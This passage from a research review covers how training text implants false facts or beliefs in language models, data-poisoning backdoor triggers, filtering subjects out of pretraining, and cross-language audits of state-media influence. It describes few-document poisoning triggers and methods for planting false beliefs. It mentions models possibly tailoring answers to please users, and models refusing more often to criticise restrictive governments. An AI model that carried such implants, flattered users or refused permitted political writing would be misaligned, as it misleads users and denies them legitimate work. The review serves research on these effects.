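Slocum and colleagues used two kinds of probe. They trained the first, a standard truth probe, on 200 general-knowledge questions and then applied it to the implanted claims. For all but the most blatant errors, the probe mostly classed the false claim as true and the fact it had replaced as false. However, it gave similar results when the researchers merely stated the false claims in the prompt, and the model abandoned those claims when challenged. A "true" result from such a probe is therefore weak evidence that the model deeply believes a claim.

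For the stricter probe, the researchers looked for any single direction in the model's activations that separates implanted falsehoods from true statements. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, trained the probe on all but one of them, and tested it on the one left out. The probe detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, as the table shows.

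Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe may have picked up traces of the synthetic documents' style. Those documents used words of surprise more often than ordinary web pages do. Including true implanted facts controls for only part of this effect.

### Answers that change more than decisions

A model may repeat a false claim when asked directly without using it much elsewhere. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) compared models trained on false content with models trained on matching true content. With 1,000 false examples in training, all eight models gave the false answer to a direct question at least 95.8 percent of the time. In a game called Guess the Capital, where the same facts should have guided a choice between cards, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points.

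In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, models used implanted claims in practical tasks much more, possibly because the training documents were more varied. When the researchers generated the same number of documents (40,000) from fewer prompts, the model's direct answers hardly changed, but it used the claim less in related tasks. State news that many outlets copy word for word might likewise teach a model to repeat a claim more than to rely on it.

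Tian and Rizoiu also trained models on misleading Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The models asserted that people had been arrested for arson, even when they did not repeat the posts' inflated number. They also did so when the training text gave the number as 24 but kept the misleading wording. Checking only the numbers would have missed this effect.

### Opinions without a stated claim

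Text can also convey a belief without stating it. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. The reactions expressed one of six beliefs about the self: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. There were about 343 reactions for each belief, and no more than 1.2 percent of them contained a word naming the belief.

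The researchers then tested the models on a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offered six replies to each situation, one for each belief. The model's choice was the reply to which it gave the highest probability, adjusted for length. The researchers analysed kinds of response that were not part of the training, such as what a person notices or how they explain a setback. Before training, the models chose a given belief 16.7 percent of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. Training raised this by 14 to 24 percentage points. Training on neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect, and a general shift towards positive or negative replies explained only part of the increase.

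The beliefs also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on the reactions of someone who feels incapable answered "I don't know" more often to factual questions. They chose that option about three to six times as often as models trained on the opposite belief, on questions that both could answer when it was not offered. An "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that a model never learned a fact, even if its developer never trained it to suppress that fact.

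If political beliefs spread in the same way, news that only ever shows citizens reacting with gratitude or alarm could change a model's opinions without making a checkable claim. News mostly reports other people's reactions, and the effect persisted when the researchers presented the sentences as the thoughts of another person, "Sam", although the shift in Llama 3.1 8B fell from 22.0 to 16.5 points. Replacing some of the replies with replies from a different belief made the result less specific to the original belief than replacing them with neutral ones did. By analogy, dissenting text in a corpus might weaken the effect of state media, and censorship might strengthen that effect by removing the dissenting text.

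Wu and colleagues tested beliefs about the self, not about governments, so their result is only an analogy. The shift shrank to between 44 and 88 percent of its original size when the model played a different role, and they did not test whether it persists when the model is given contrary evidence.

A more directly political experiment, *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, trained models on liberal or conservative conversations. The ideological shift was weaker on questions further from the training topics, but it still affected results on a separate test of gender bias. Earlier text can also change what a model learns from post-training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the values their developer intended, before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models with identical later training could adopt different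 values, depending on which documents they had seen first.

### How much text is needed

The smallest dose in this literature comes from work on security. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a fixed string of characters, the trigger, followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training tokens.

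| Experiment | Text added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens | Gibberish after a trigger |
| Wu and colleagues | About 343 short replies, used up to eight times | A shift of 14 to 24 points towards a belief about the self |
| Slocum and colleagues | 2,000 to 10,000 documents, about 1 to 5 million tokens | A plausible false fact typically takes hold |
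| Waight and colleagues | 6,400 excerpts, at most 3.3 million tokens | More favourable answers about China in almost 80 percent of comparisons |

Waight and colleagues first tested the model after 6,400 examples, so the last row does not establish a minimum. The other rows are also not directly comparable, because Souly and colleagues spread their documents throughout pretraining, while the other three studies trained existing models further on added text.

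A trigger can be taught with few documents because the string appears nowhere else in the corpus. All 250 documents containing it continue with gibberish, and adding billions of tokens of other text doesn't change that. A model trained on a false account of a real event also learns from every other account in the corpus. If the corpus already holds 1,000 passages about the event, 250 new ones make up 20 percent of the total. If it holds 100,000, they make up about 0.25 percent. A larger corpus will usually contain more passages about the event, so a fixed number of documents should have less effect on a well-covered subject. A few hundred documents might be enough on a subject that almost nobody else writes about, but Souly and colleagues did not test factual claims.

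A learned response to a trigger also doesn't meet the definition of belief. The model behaves normally without the trigger, and in a second experiment, where the trigger switched the model's output from English to German, similar strings rarely had that effect. The response doesn't involve a claim about the world that the model could use in another language or task. Further training on clean text also made the switch to German less reliable.

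The quantity of text matters less for beliefs than the table might suggest. Slocum and colleagues found that for the more plausible claims, repeating 2,000 documents many times worked about as well as using 40,000 different ones. For one blatant falsehood, using the smaller set lowered the rate of belief from 80 to 50 percent. Training worked considerably better when the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly, as state-scripted news tends to do.

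Signs of a document's reliability made little difference to what models believed. It didn't matter whether the documents cited real institutions, invented ones or none. Even a notice at the top of every document, stating that the text was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, weakened belief only in the blatantly false claims. Labelling state media in a corpus may therefore do little to limit its influence, although none of these studies tested such labels in pretraining from scratch.

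Using a larger model does not clearly protect against false training text. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false facts in models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, and the models' belief in those facts stayed level or grew stronger with size. They also used synthetic conversations to implant false facts in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, and the effect was strongest in the largest model.

Placing a claim in the prompt requires no training, but has a shallower effect. Slocum and colleagues found that prompted models used false claims in practical tasks but often abandoned them in debate. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested training a model to accept whatever facts its prompt lists, using about 200 to 500 documents for each training fact. This worked better than prompting alone, but under repeated challenge the model still abandoned the claims more easily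 than claims implanted with 10,000 documents each. A chatbot may be similarly quick to abandon a false claim it finds in a web search, at least if the user knows enough to challenge it.

None of these experiments settles whether the effect of state-coordinated text in a real corpus depends on its absolute amount or its share of the corpus. CulturaX contains hundreds of times more documents that match state-coordinated media than Slocum and colleagues needed to implant a single claim. But those documents cover many subjects and are mixed with far more text from other sources, whereas synthetic documents made up half of the training mixture in the implantation experiments. A direct test would train models from scratch on corpora that differ only in how much state-coordinated text they contain and how much independent text on the same subjects remains.

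## Experiments that remove text from training

Experiments that add text show what a model learns from an account repeated many times in its training data, but deletion may leave no account to learn from. When a user asks about the missing subject, the model might answer "I don't know", invent an answer, use a fact learned from text in another language, or infer the fact from texts that the censor missed. Only experiments that remove text can show which of these happens.

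Such experiments are also harder to run, because researchers can't remove text from a model's training data after the model is trained. They have to repeat all or part of pretraining without that text, so most use small models.

### Replacing the documents behind a fact

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation needed by repeating only a short stretch of pretraining. They used the 1-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of OLMo 2, a family of models whose developer has published the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

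The researchers looked for facts that the model got wrong up to one checkpoint and right from the next one on. Each fact linked two names, such as France and its capital, Paris, and the model had to pick the second name from a list. They then searched the text the model trained on between the two checkpoints for documents that mention both names. They replaced each of these with an unrelated document, nearly always of the same length, and repeated the training from the earlier checkpoint, keeping all the other documents in the same order.

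Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above what a model would score by always guessing the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the model from learning the facts at all. This required replacing 17 to 44 percent of the documents in that stretch of training, compared with 0.5 to 4.7 percent in the narrower version. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the edits had not made the model worse in general.

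These results probably overstate how well a fact survives deletion. The experiment changed only 150 to 500 training steps, and the model had already read earlier documents about the same names. The model may also have linked the names through a chain of documents, none of which mentions both. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Finding the right documents was also difficult. For exam questions that can't be reduced to a pair of names, Nadkarni and colleagues used search methods to rank the documents and replaced about 1,000 per question. On one set of science questions, this lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 89.8 to 48.3 percent, where guessing would score about 25. But in a sample of the selected documents, GPT-5 rated only 10 to 61 percent as containing enough information to answer the question, depending on the search method and the question set. A censor's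 filter is likely to have the same problem, removing many documents that don't state the fact and missing some that do.

### Removing a subject from one language

A government may control most of what people publish in its own language but little of what they publish in English. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (Oji, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can use facts from English when they are missing from its Persian training data. The researchers took a small model with 572 million weights, trained on 187 billion tokens of mainly English text, and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. Different copies received different versions of the Persian text, from which the researchers had tried to remove 500 facts.

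To test a fact, the researchers gave the model five versions of a Persian sentence, only one of them true, and counted the version it gave the highest probability as its answer. The false versions were close to the truth, so a sentence about a capital might name the country's largest other city instead. Guessing would score 20 percent, but the original English model scored 26.0 percent, so the researchers treated 26.0 percent as the floor.

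| Persian training text | Reduction in text | Correct in Persian, all facts | Facts the model knew in English | Facts it got wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original English model) | – | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% |
| Complete | 0 | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% |
| No sentence naming both subject and object | 0.61% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% |
| No sentence naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% |
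| Random sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 8.09% | 28.0% | 35.6% | 19.7% |

One of the facts was that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. Removing only the sentences that name both the subject (Einstein) and the object (Princeton) had less than half the effect of removing every sentence that names the subject. Oji and colleagues think the model learned the remaining facts from neighbouring sentences. One sentence might introduce Einstein and the next might say that he died in Princeton. The last column, which covers facts the model got wrong in English, supports this explanation. The model is unlikely to have carried these facts over from English, yet it got 30.1 percent of them right in Persian after the narrower removal. After the broader removal, the figure fell to the level of the original English model.

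The random removal served as a control. It took out almost as much text as the broader removal but kept every sentence that named a subject or an object, and accuracy did not fall. The missing facts, rather than the smaller corpus, therefore explain the drop.

The lowest score came from replacing each sentence about a subject with a neutral one that kept the name but gave no relevant facts. Removing the name entirely gave a score only 22 questions higher out of 500, and the repetitive wording of the neutral sentences may have caused the difference. If the difference also holds for natural text, a model could find it harder to identify a person whose name appears only in sentences without relevant facts than one whose name never appears in that language.

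Some facts carried over from English to Persian, but most didn't. After the broader removal, the model got 39.9 percent of the facts it knew in English right in Persian, compared with 27.5 percent for the original model. Success depended on how often the English corpus mentioned the subject. Accuracy stayed near the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions and reached 46 to 51 percent for those with 100,000 to 10 million. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of only 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for the others. Of the facts it knew in English, the model got 25.0 percent right in Persian for Persian-related subjects and 41.5 percent for the others.

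The false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted in English carried over to other languages much more readily. Those languages included Arabic, Russian and Korean, so the difference in script between Persian and English can't fully explain the contrast. Model size may matter more, since their model had over 100 times as many weights. They also trained it on up to 40,000 documents about each claim, far more than most real facts receive.

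A government that censors only text in its own language should therefore be able to erase a subject from a model most easily when foreigners rarely write about it, as with a local official or a strike in a small city.

### Inferring a deleted fact from scattered evidence

Even if a censor removes every document that states a fact, other documents may imply it. For example, if a censor deletes all reports of a massacre, the remaining texts might still mention a curfew, cancelled trains and a series of resignations in the same week. No single document reveals the massacre, but a model trained on all of them might infer that something violent happened.

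Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested a simple version of this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 further on the distances between a place called "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The place was Paris, but no training example gave its real name. They hid five cities this way, with about 5,000 examples for each.

When the researchers asked which city a code stood for, the models named it correctly 56 percent of the time. In a multiple-choice question about the food people eat there, they gave the right answer an average probability of 57 percent, even when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. The models could therefore use the inferred location in a different task, which is part of what it means to believe a claim. They did this without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances in the prompt. When the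 researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of training the models on them, the models essentially failed.

The models were less reliable on harder problems. Trained on pairs of inputs and outputs, they could define most simple arithmetic functions but struggled with more complex ones. When the training data mixed two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair more often than chance but did poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of the time were unlikely to make inferences complex enough to matter for safety.

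Both models are several generations old, so their failures are weak evidence of what a current model could infer. The artificial data is a more lasting limitation. Every example about City 50337 used the same code and gave a usable clue, whereas the clues in a real corpus are scattered among unrelated documents and rarely labeled.

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises several later experiments that found broader kinds of inference. Models trained to write insecure code could describe their own code as insecure, although the training examples didn't describe it that way. A model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act more generally as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

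Models can also learn to rely on some sources more than others. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes experiments in which models learned more from sources that other training data supported than from sources it contradicted. A censor who deletes evidence against an official outlet might therefore make flooding more effective, because that evidence could have taught a model to discount the outlet.

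These experiments all train a finished model on specially prepared data. Research on grammar comes closer to removing text from the original training. *Natural Ungrokking* (Li and Sreedhar, 2026) cites two studies that trained models on corpora with no direct examples of a particular construction, and the models acquired it anyway. But a grammatical construction resembles many others in the language, while a death toll or the name of an arrested protester can be inferred from very little else. A model might infer that a massacre took place without being able to say how many people died.

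### Filtering out a whole subject

The best evidence that deleting training text can leave a real gap in a model's knowledge comes from research on preventing models from helping people make biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with text about related areas of biology and some without it. They tested the models on questions that are harmless in themselves but require knowledge of those areas.

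The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. It removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A milder version used a trained classifier to restore some of the flagged documents in the final stage.

The filtered models scored no better than chance when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but a model can often answer those without knowing the subject. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46 percent on the original version of the test, which has four options per question. Filtering caused no apparent loss on other subjects.

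The gap also lasted through further training. The filtered models resisted learning the subject over 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models could withstand when their developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid one of the main suppression methods but had no effect on the filtered models. This is what one would expect if the filtered models had never learned the information and the others had kept it but stopped outputting it.

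Filtering may work even better in larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases within them. When they removed only the words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods had a greater effect in larger models.

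Models learn from short passages even when the rest of the document is about something else. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. A filter that judges each document only by its main topic would leave such passages in the corpus.

Some answers from their filtered medical models were repetitive or irrelevant, but others were mostly coherent and completely false, such as one that called dry lips a possible symptom of cancer or heart disease. The models could still tell medical text from other text, and the researchers could train them to refuse medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model trained without the medical phrases refused about twice as often as the unfiltered one, so a refusal doesn't prove that a model knows the answer.

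More recent work questions how durable these gaps are. In *DETER* (2026), a model of about 1 billion weights that had missed medical text in pretraining caught up with an unfiltered model after about 100,000 tokens of new medical text, roughly the length of a novel. However, the paper measured how well the model predicted medical text, which depends on vocabulary and style as well as facts. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes that missing information alone explains why the models in *Deep Ignorance* relearned so slowly. Both objections concern how quickly a model can learn a subject from new text, and neither implies that the filtered models still knew the removed facts.

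A user can also supply the missing information in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. A chatbot that never learned about a banned event could likewise report it correctly if a web search returned an uncensored page.

Deleting text from training data is probably less effective at changing a model's opinions than at removing facts. Other researchers have found that removing toxic text does not reliably make models behave better. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies. By the same reasoning, a censor could more easily remove knowledge of an event from a model than make the model favour the government.

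They also had a language model rewrite the relevant documents with errors, to replace the missing knowledge with falsehoods. This added little to the effect of filtering. They suspect the errors didn't form a coherent account because the model rewrote each document separately. Slocum and colleagues, who had more success with false claims, wrote their documents to agree with one another.

### Losing a rule whose examples remain

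A model can also lose something it has learned while the evidence for it is still in the corpus. Li and Sreedhar trained a model with 11.5 million weights on web text and tested whether it continued sentences such as "Sue cried because" with "she". By step 925 it preferred "she" in 94 percent of these tests. By step 3,500 it almost always preferred "he", although examples of "she" following a female name still appeared in the training data at the same rate. The more general pattern, that "he" was more common in the corpus as a whole, had displaced the rarer rule.

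The same kind of model kept the rule in all nine runs on a corpus of simple children's stories, where "she" often follows a girl's name. Changing "she" to "he" after girls' names in those stories made the model lose the rule. Li and Sreedhar also tried to restore the rule in the web-trained model by adding supporting examples to the web text at up to three times the rate in the stories, but no run produced a recovery that passed the researchers' checks.

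By analogy, if a filter removed most of the texts giving a minority account, the dominant account might displace what remained. The analogy is weak, because the experiment concerned a grammatical rule and a model 600 times smaller than those in *Deep Ignorance*. In publicly available models, the loss shrank as model size increased and was gone by 410 million weights. There is no evidence that commercial models, which are far larger, lose facts in this way.

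### When deletion should work

None of these experiments removed text about an event that a government actually censors, but they suggest when removing it should work. The filter has to cover the whole subject, not just particular phrases. The remaining text must contain few clues to the event, and the corpus must not cover the event well in another language.

Filtering out whole subjects removes a lot of text. Using a list of just 437 subjects, Oji and colleagues removed 14 times as much Persian text when they filtered by subject as when they removed only sentences naming both the subject and the object. A developer might accept losing that text for a few banned names, but not for thousands of common ones.

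The 1989 Tiananmen protests would be hard to delete completely from training data because they left many indirect traces and people outside China have written about them at length in English. A model trained on both languages should learn about them even if its developer removes every mention from the Chinese text, although it may recall less when asked in Chinese. A strike in a small Chinese city would be much easier to delete if only a few local posts described it and the platform removed them within hours. A model would probably know nothing about that strike even if its developer had filtered nothing.

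## Audits that ask the same question in different languages

Outside researchers can look for the influence of state-coordinated text on a commercial model by asking it the same question in two languages, since they can't remove that text from its training data. A model draws more on text in the language of the question, so its Chinese answers should depend more on Chinese text than its English answers do. If the Chinese text is more favourable to China's government, the Chinese answers should be too, even when the developer is American and no Chinese censor regulates the model.

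The lack of a gap between languages doesn't prove that state text had no effect on a model. Suppose a corpus holds 900 English passages about a Chinese institution, 300 of them favourable, and 100 Chinese passages, 90 of them favourable. A model that kept the two languages entirely apart would give a favourable answer 33 percent of the time in English and 90 percent in Chinese. A model that pooled them would do so 39 percent of the time in both, showing no gap even though the Chinese text had raised its English figure from 33 percent. Real models fall somewhere between these two. Waight and colleagues note that a company could also close the gap by translating questions behind the scenes, which would hide the influence without removing it.

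### Chinese and English answers about China

In their fourth study, Waight and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 questions such as whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether China's legislature is a "rubber stamp". They asked each question in Chinese and in English, then translated the answers so that raters saw both in the same language and didn't know which language each had come from. The raters, nine research assistants fluent in Chinese, chose the answer that reflected better on the leader, institution or country in question. The researchers had registered the design in advance.

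On 70 questions about China, an average of 75.3 percent of the raters chose the answer to the question asked in Chinese. On 191 control questions about other subjects, the average was 52.8 percent, close to chance, but most raters preferred the Chinese answer on some of these subjects and the English answer on others. The control questions covered the leaders of Russia and North Korea as well as Western politicians, so not all of the subjects were neutral.

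The researchers then used a language model as the judge to compare answers to 828 questions about six countries. On questions about China, the judge preferred the Chinese answer 68.8 percent of the time for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 88.2 percent for the larger Claude Opus. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 72.6 percent for GPT-3.5 and 84.0 percent for GPT-4o. The gap was wider in each company's more capable model. Questions about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern, but on Russia and North Korea the judge preferred the Chinese answer 53.5 to 77.8 percent of the time.

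Few people ask a chatbot whether Xi is an autocrat, so the fifth study used real questions that mention Xi or the Chinese Communist Party. It took 822 from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users of a free ChatGPT interface agreed to share, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese. The researchers added the questions from the Chinese sites after a referee objected that WildChat's volunteers might not be typical users, but people wrote those questions for other people rather than a chatbot.

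The researchers estimate that only about 1.7 percent of the Chinese conversations in WildChat concern Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 such conversations, 30 percent of users wanted information or an opinion, and 47 percent wanted the model to write something, such as a school essay. Some of the favourable text may reach readers who never used the chatbot.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

If state control of the media causes the gap, the gap should also appear in other countries with state-controlled media. The sixth study tested this in 37 countries, each home to at least 70 percent of the world's speakers of its main language. The 70 percent threshold matters because text in a language spoken in many countries, such as Spanish, comes from many media systems. The 37 countries do not include China or Russia.

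Waight and colleagues asked four models 4,941 questions, about 134 per country, in English and in the local language. They compared the results with each country's score on the World Press Freedom Index, which Reporters Without Borders publishes. The less free a country's press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed little difference between languages, and some answers from the OpenAI models were less favourable in the local language.

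The pattern held with other measures of media freedom. It also held when Spanish replaced English as the comparison language, so unusually critical English text can't be the whole explanation. When Chinese was the comparison language, it held for three of the four models. The pattern generally didn't appear when the models were asked about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. It was much weaker on questions about individual leaders, especially for the Claude models, which tend to avoid judging politicians.

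Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the index's two lowest categories, among them Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Pakistan and Türkiye. Press freedom also tends to be higher in richer and more democratic countries, and a correlation across so few countries can't separate these effects. Models may instead give blander and more positive answers in languages they perform poorly in, such as Turkmen. But a shortage of text doesn't explain the pattern by itself, because Estonian and Icelandic are also small languages and are spoken in countries with a fairly free press.

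### Repeating the audits on newer models

The researchers ran most of these audits in 2023 and 2024, and the newest model dates from 2024. They have since repeated several on newer models and published the results on a project website. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how much more favourable the local-language answers are than the English ones. This means the gap tends to be larger where the press is less free (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The site's *Cross-National Audit* uses about 135 questions per country and the same method of translating and judging pairs of answers.

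Every newer model still gave more favourable answers about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models tended to be even more positive in Chinese than the older ones. Two years of safety training and general improvement have not removed the gap. The original team got these results with the same method it used before, so any flaw in the method would affect both rounds.

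### Other explanations for the gap

The sixth study provides the best evidence against the idea that ordinary patriotism, rather than state involvement, makes Chinese answers favour China. If the gap arose because people often write warmly about their own country, Danish answers should favour Denmark and Swedish answers should favour Sweden, but there is little or no such effect in the countries with the freest press. Chinese answers are also more favourable about Russia and North Korea, which fits the influence of state media better than patriotism, since Chinese state media help to justify other authoritarian governments.

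But press freedom could affect the text in more than one way. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that competition between news outlets increases the demand for negative stories. A free press therefore publishes criticism in the local language that a controlled press leaves out. The sixth study can't separate the effect of what governments published from the effect of missing criticism, so it is evidence for the combined effect of flooding, deletion and self-censorship.

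Translation could distort the comparison, because a translated question may not mean quite the same thing and a translated answer may lose some of its tone. To limit the effect of lost tone, the researchers had each pair of answers judged twice, once in each language. In the sixth study, the OpenAI models' results were much the same either way, while the Claude models' results were somewhat weaker when the judge read the answers in the local language. The researchers also left out languages that GPT-4o translated unreliably. These steps don't fully solve the problem with translated questions, because a word such as "autocrat" can be harsher in one language than in another.

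The design of the comparisons and two checks reduce the concern about using language models as judges. Claude Opus judged the Claude models and GPT-4o judged OpenAI's, but both answers in a pair came from the same model, so a judge's preference for its own company's style would not favour either language. Having GPT-4o judge the Claude answers gave similar results. For the fourth study, the researchers also used a sample of human ratings to correct the judge's errors, and the estimates barely changed. But the human raters worked in Chinese and English, so we can be less sure that the judge assessed Tajik or Urdu answers accurately.

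Tailoring is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A model might infer from a question in Chinese that the user supports the Chinese government, and adjust its answer to please them. Tailoring could also explain the favourable answers about Russia, and even the 37-country pattern, if a model predicts that Danes will criticise their government and Turkmens will praise theirs. A tailored answer would still mislead the user, but the model wouldn't believe it in the sense used here, because it would drop the claim for a different user. Researchers could test this by asking in Chinese while describing the user as a critic of the party, or in English while describing them as a supporter. If the answers followed the description rather than the language, tailoring would be the better explanation.

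### Whether the six studies support the conclusion together

Waight and colleagues say that no single piece of their evidence is decisive, but argue that state media control best explains the results of all six studies. The first study found state-coordinated text in an open corpus, and the second found signs of it in commercial models. In the second, the researchers gave models the first ten words of 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases from state-coordinated media. The models completed 3 to almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Messing reports much higher rates for newer models. The third study showed that further pretraining on state-coordinated text can make a model's answers more favourable, and the other three found the expected pattern in commercial models.

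The weak point is the link between the third study and the rest. The experiment shows a cause in a small model, and the audits show a matching pattern in large ones. One of the paper's referees objected that the experiment didn't reflect commercial training. The researchers replied that the experiment was only suggestive, which was why they had paired it with audits of commercial models.

A side study of vaccines supports the general mechanism without involving political opinion. The researchers asked models, in many languages, when children should receive each vaccine dose, and compared the answers with official national schedules. The American schedule was the most common answer in every language. For countries with a different schedule, models gave the national timing more often when most of the language's speakers lived in that country. This suggests that official text can affect a model's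 factual answers in a particular language, although a model that infers where the user lives would produce the same result.

Together, the studies make it likely that controlled media environments affect commercial models. Each rival explanation accounts for some of the results, but ordinary patriotism, translation errors and judging errors would be unlikely to produce a gap that grows as press freedom falls. The studies don't establish how much of the gap comes from scripted news, or that any government intended the effect. Waight and colleagues think the influence has so far been indirect and unintentional.

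### Writing tasks in two languages

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, tested the language gap independently, without asking models for their opinions. They inserted 60 political issues from American and Chinese news into realistic requests, such as for a letter or the plot of a novel. Each model received 36,000 requests, half in English and half in Chinese. They used a language model, which they had checked against 500 human ratings, to sort the responses by stance, from wholly in favour to wholly against.

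The table gives the percentage of texts that were wholly in favour of the issue.

| Model | China issues, English | China issues, Chinese | US issues, English | US issues, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 6.0 | 22.1 | 10.2 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.3 (US) | 7.0 | 16.7 | 10.7 | 15.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 10.9 | 30.2 | 6.1 | 11.1 |
| Qwen-3 (China) | 6.3 | 29.5 | 4.1 | 9.2 |

All four models wrote more one-sidedly positive texts about China in Chinese, which supports Waight and colleagues' finding with a different task. But they did so on the American issues too. For GPT-4o-mini, the rise was 16.1 points on Chinese issues and 8.3 on American ones, so part of the gap may be a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese. The American issues are an imperfect control, though, because they came from Chinese news and a text in favour of one isn't necessarily praise for the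 United States. They included the role of giant pandas in diplomacy and closer cooperation between China and Russia against the United States.

The wording of the issues may also matter. For three of the four models, the Chinese issue with the largest difference between languages was "Chinese foreign influence campaigns". The English phrase suggests covert manipulation, which a literal Chinese translation may suggest less strongly. But the difference was also large for Xi Jinping's approach to governance, which is worded more neutrally. On that issue, GPT-4o-mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese.

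Lim and Röttger also compared the effect of language with the effect of a model's country of origin. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of answers have the same distribution of stances and grows as the distributions become more different. The average divergence was 0.066 between languages and 0.056 between American and Chinese models, so for these models the language of the request mattered slightly more than where the developer was based. Language mattered most on Chinese issues, while origin mattered most on many American ones. They present their results on origin as descriptive because they could not separate origin from other differences between the models, such as their pretraining and post-training data.

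### A benchmark on Taiwan

A much smaller audit concerns Taiwan, which governs itself but is claimed by China. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked 17 models ten questions in Chinese and English, such as "Is Taiwan a country?" An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and avoided a list of phrases from Chinese government rhetoric, so the score measures agreement with one side of a dispute as well as factual accuracy.

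Six of the ten American models scored lower in Chinese, as one would expect if they had learned from Chinese state text. One scored lower in English. The differences were only one or two questions out of ten. Ko states that 15 of the 17 models were biased by language, but the paper's results show a difference for only 12. The other five either scored the same in both languages on every question or failed every question in both.

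The paper reports a statistically significant difference only for DeepSeek Chat, which passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. That result relies on an approximation that is unreliable for so few questions. The model passed four questions only in Chinese and none only in English, and an exact test gives a probability of 0.125 for a split that uneven by chance. Ko suggests that the developer may have tuned the model to spread propaganda to English speakers, but calls this speculative, and the results are too weak to support it.

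The Chinese questions also used traditional characters, the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Such text is more likely to come from places outside mainland censorship, so the benchmark may understate the gap for users who write in simplified characters. No one has yet tested this by asking Ko's questions in both scripts, which would change the likely source of the relevant training text while keeping the language almost the same.

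### Refusals to criticise governments

Other researchers have kept the language fixed and changed the government they ask about. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models to produce material critical of leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about places that restrict political speech and 14 percent of requests about freer ones. Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*, lists the restrictive places as Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and the freer ones as Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

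*Chilling Political Dissent*, a commentary from the American think tank AEI, reports that all the requests came from Australia, where such criticism is legal. The Board calls the result "censorship-by-proxy", because a foreign government's restrictions limit people it doesn't govern.

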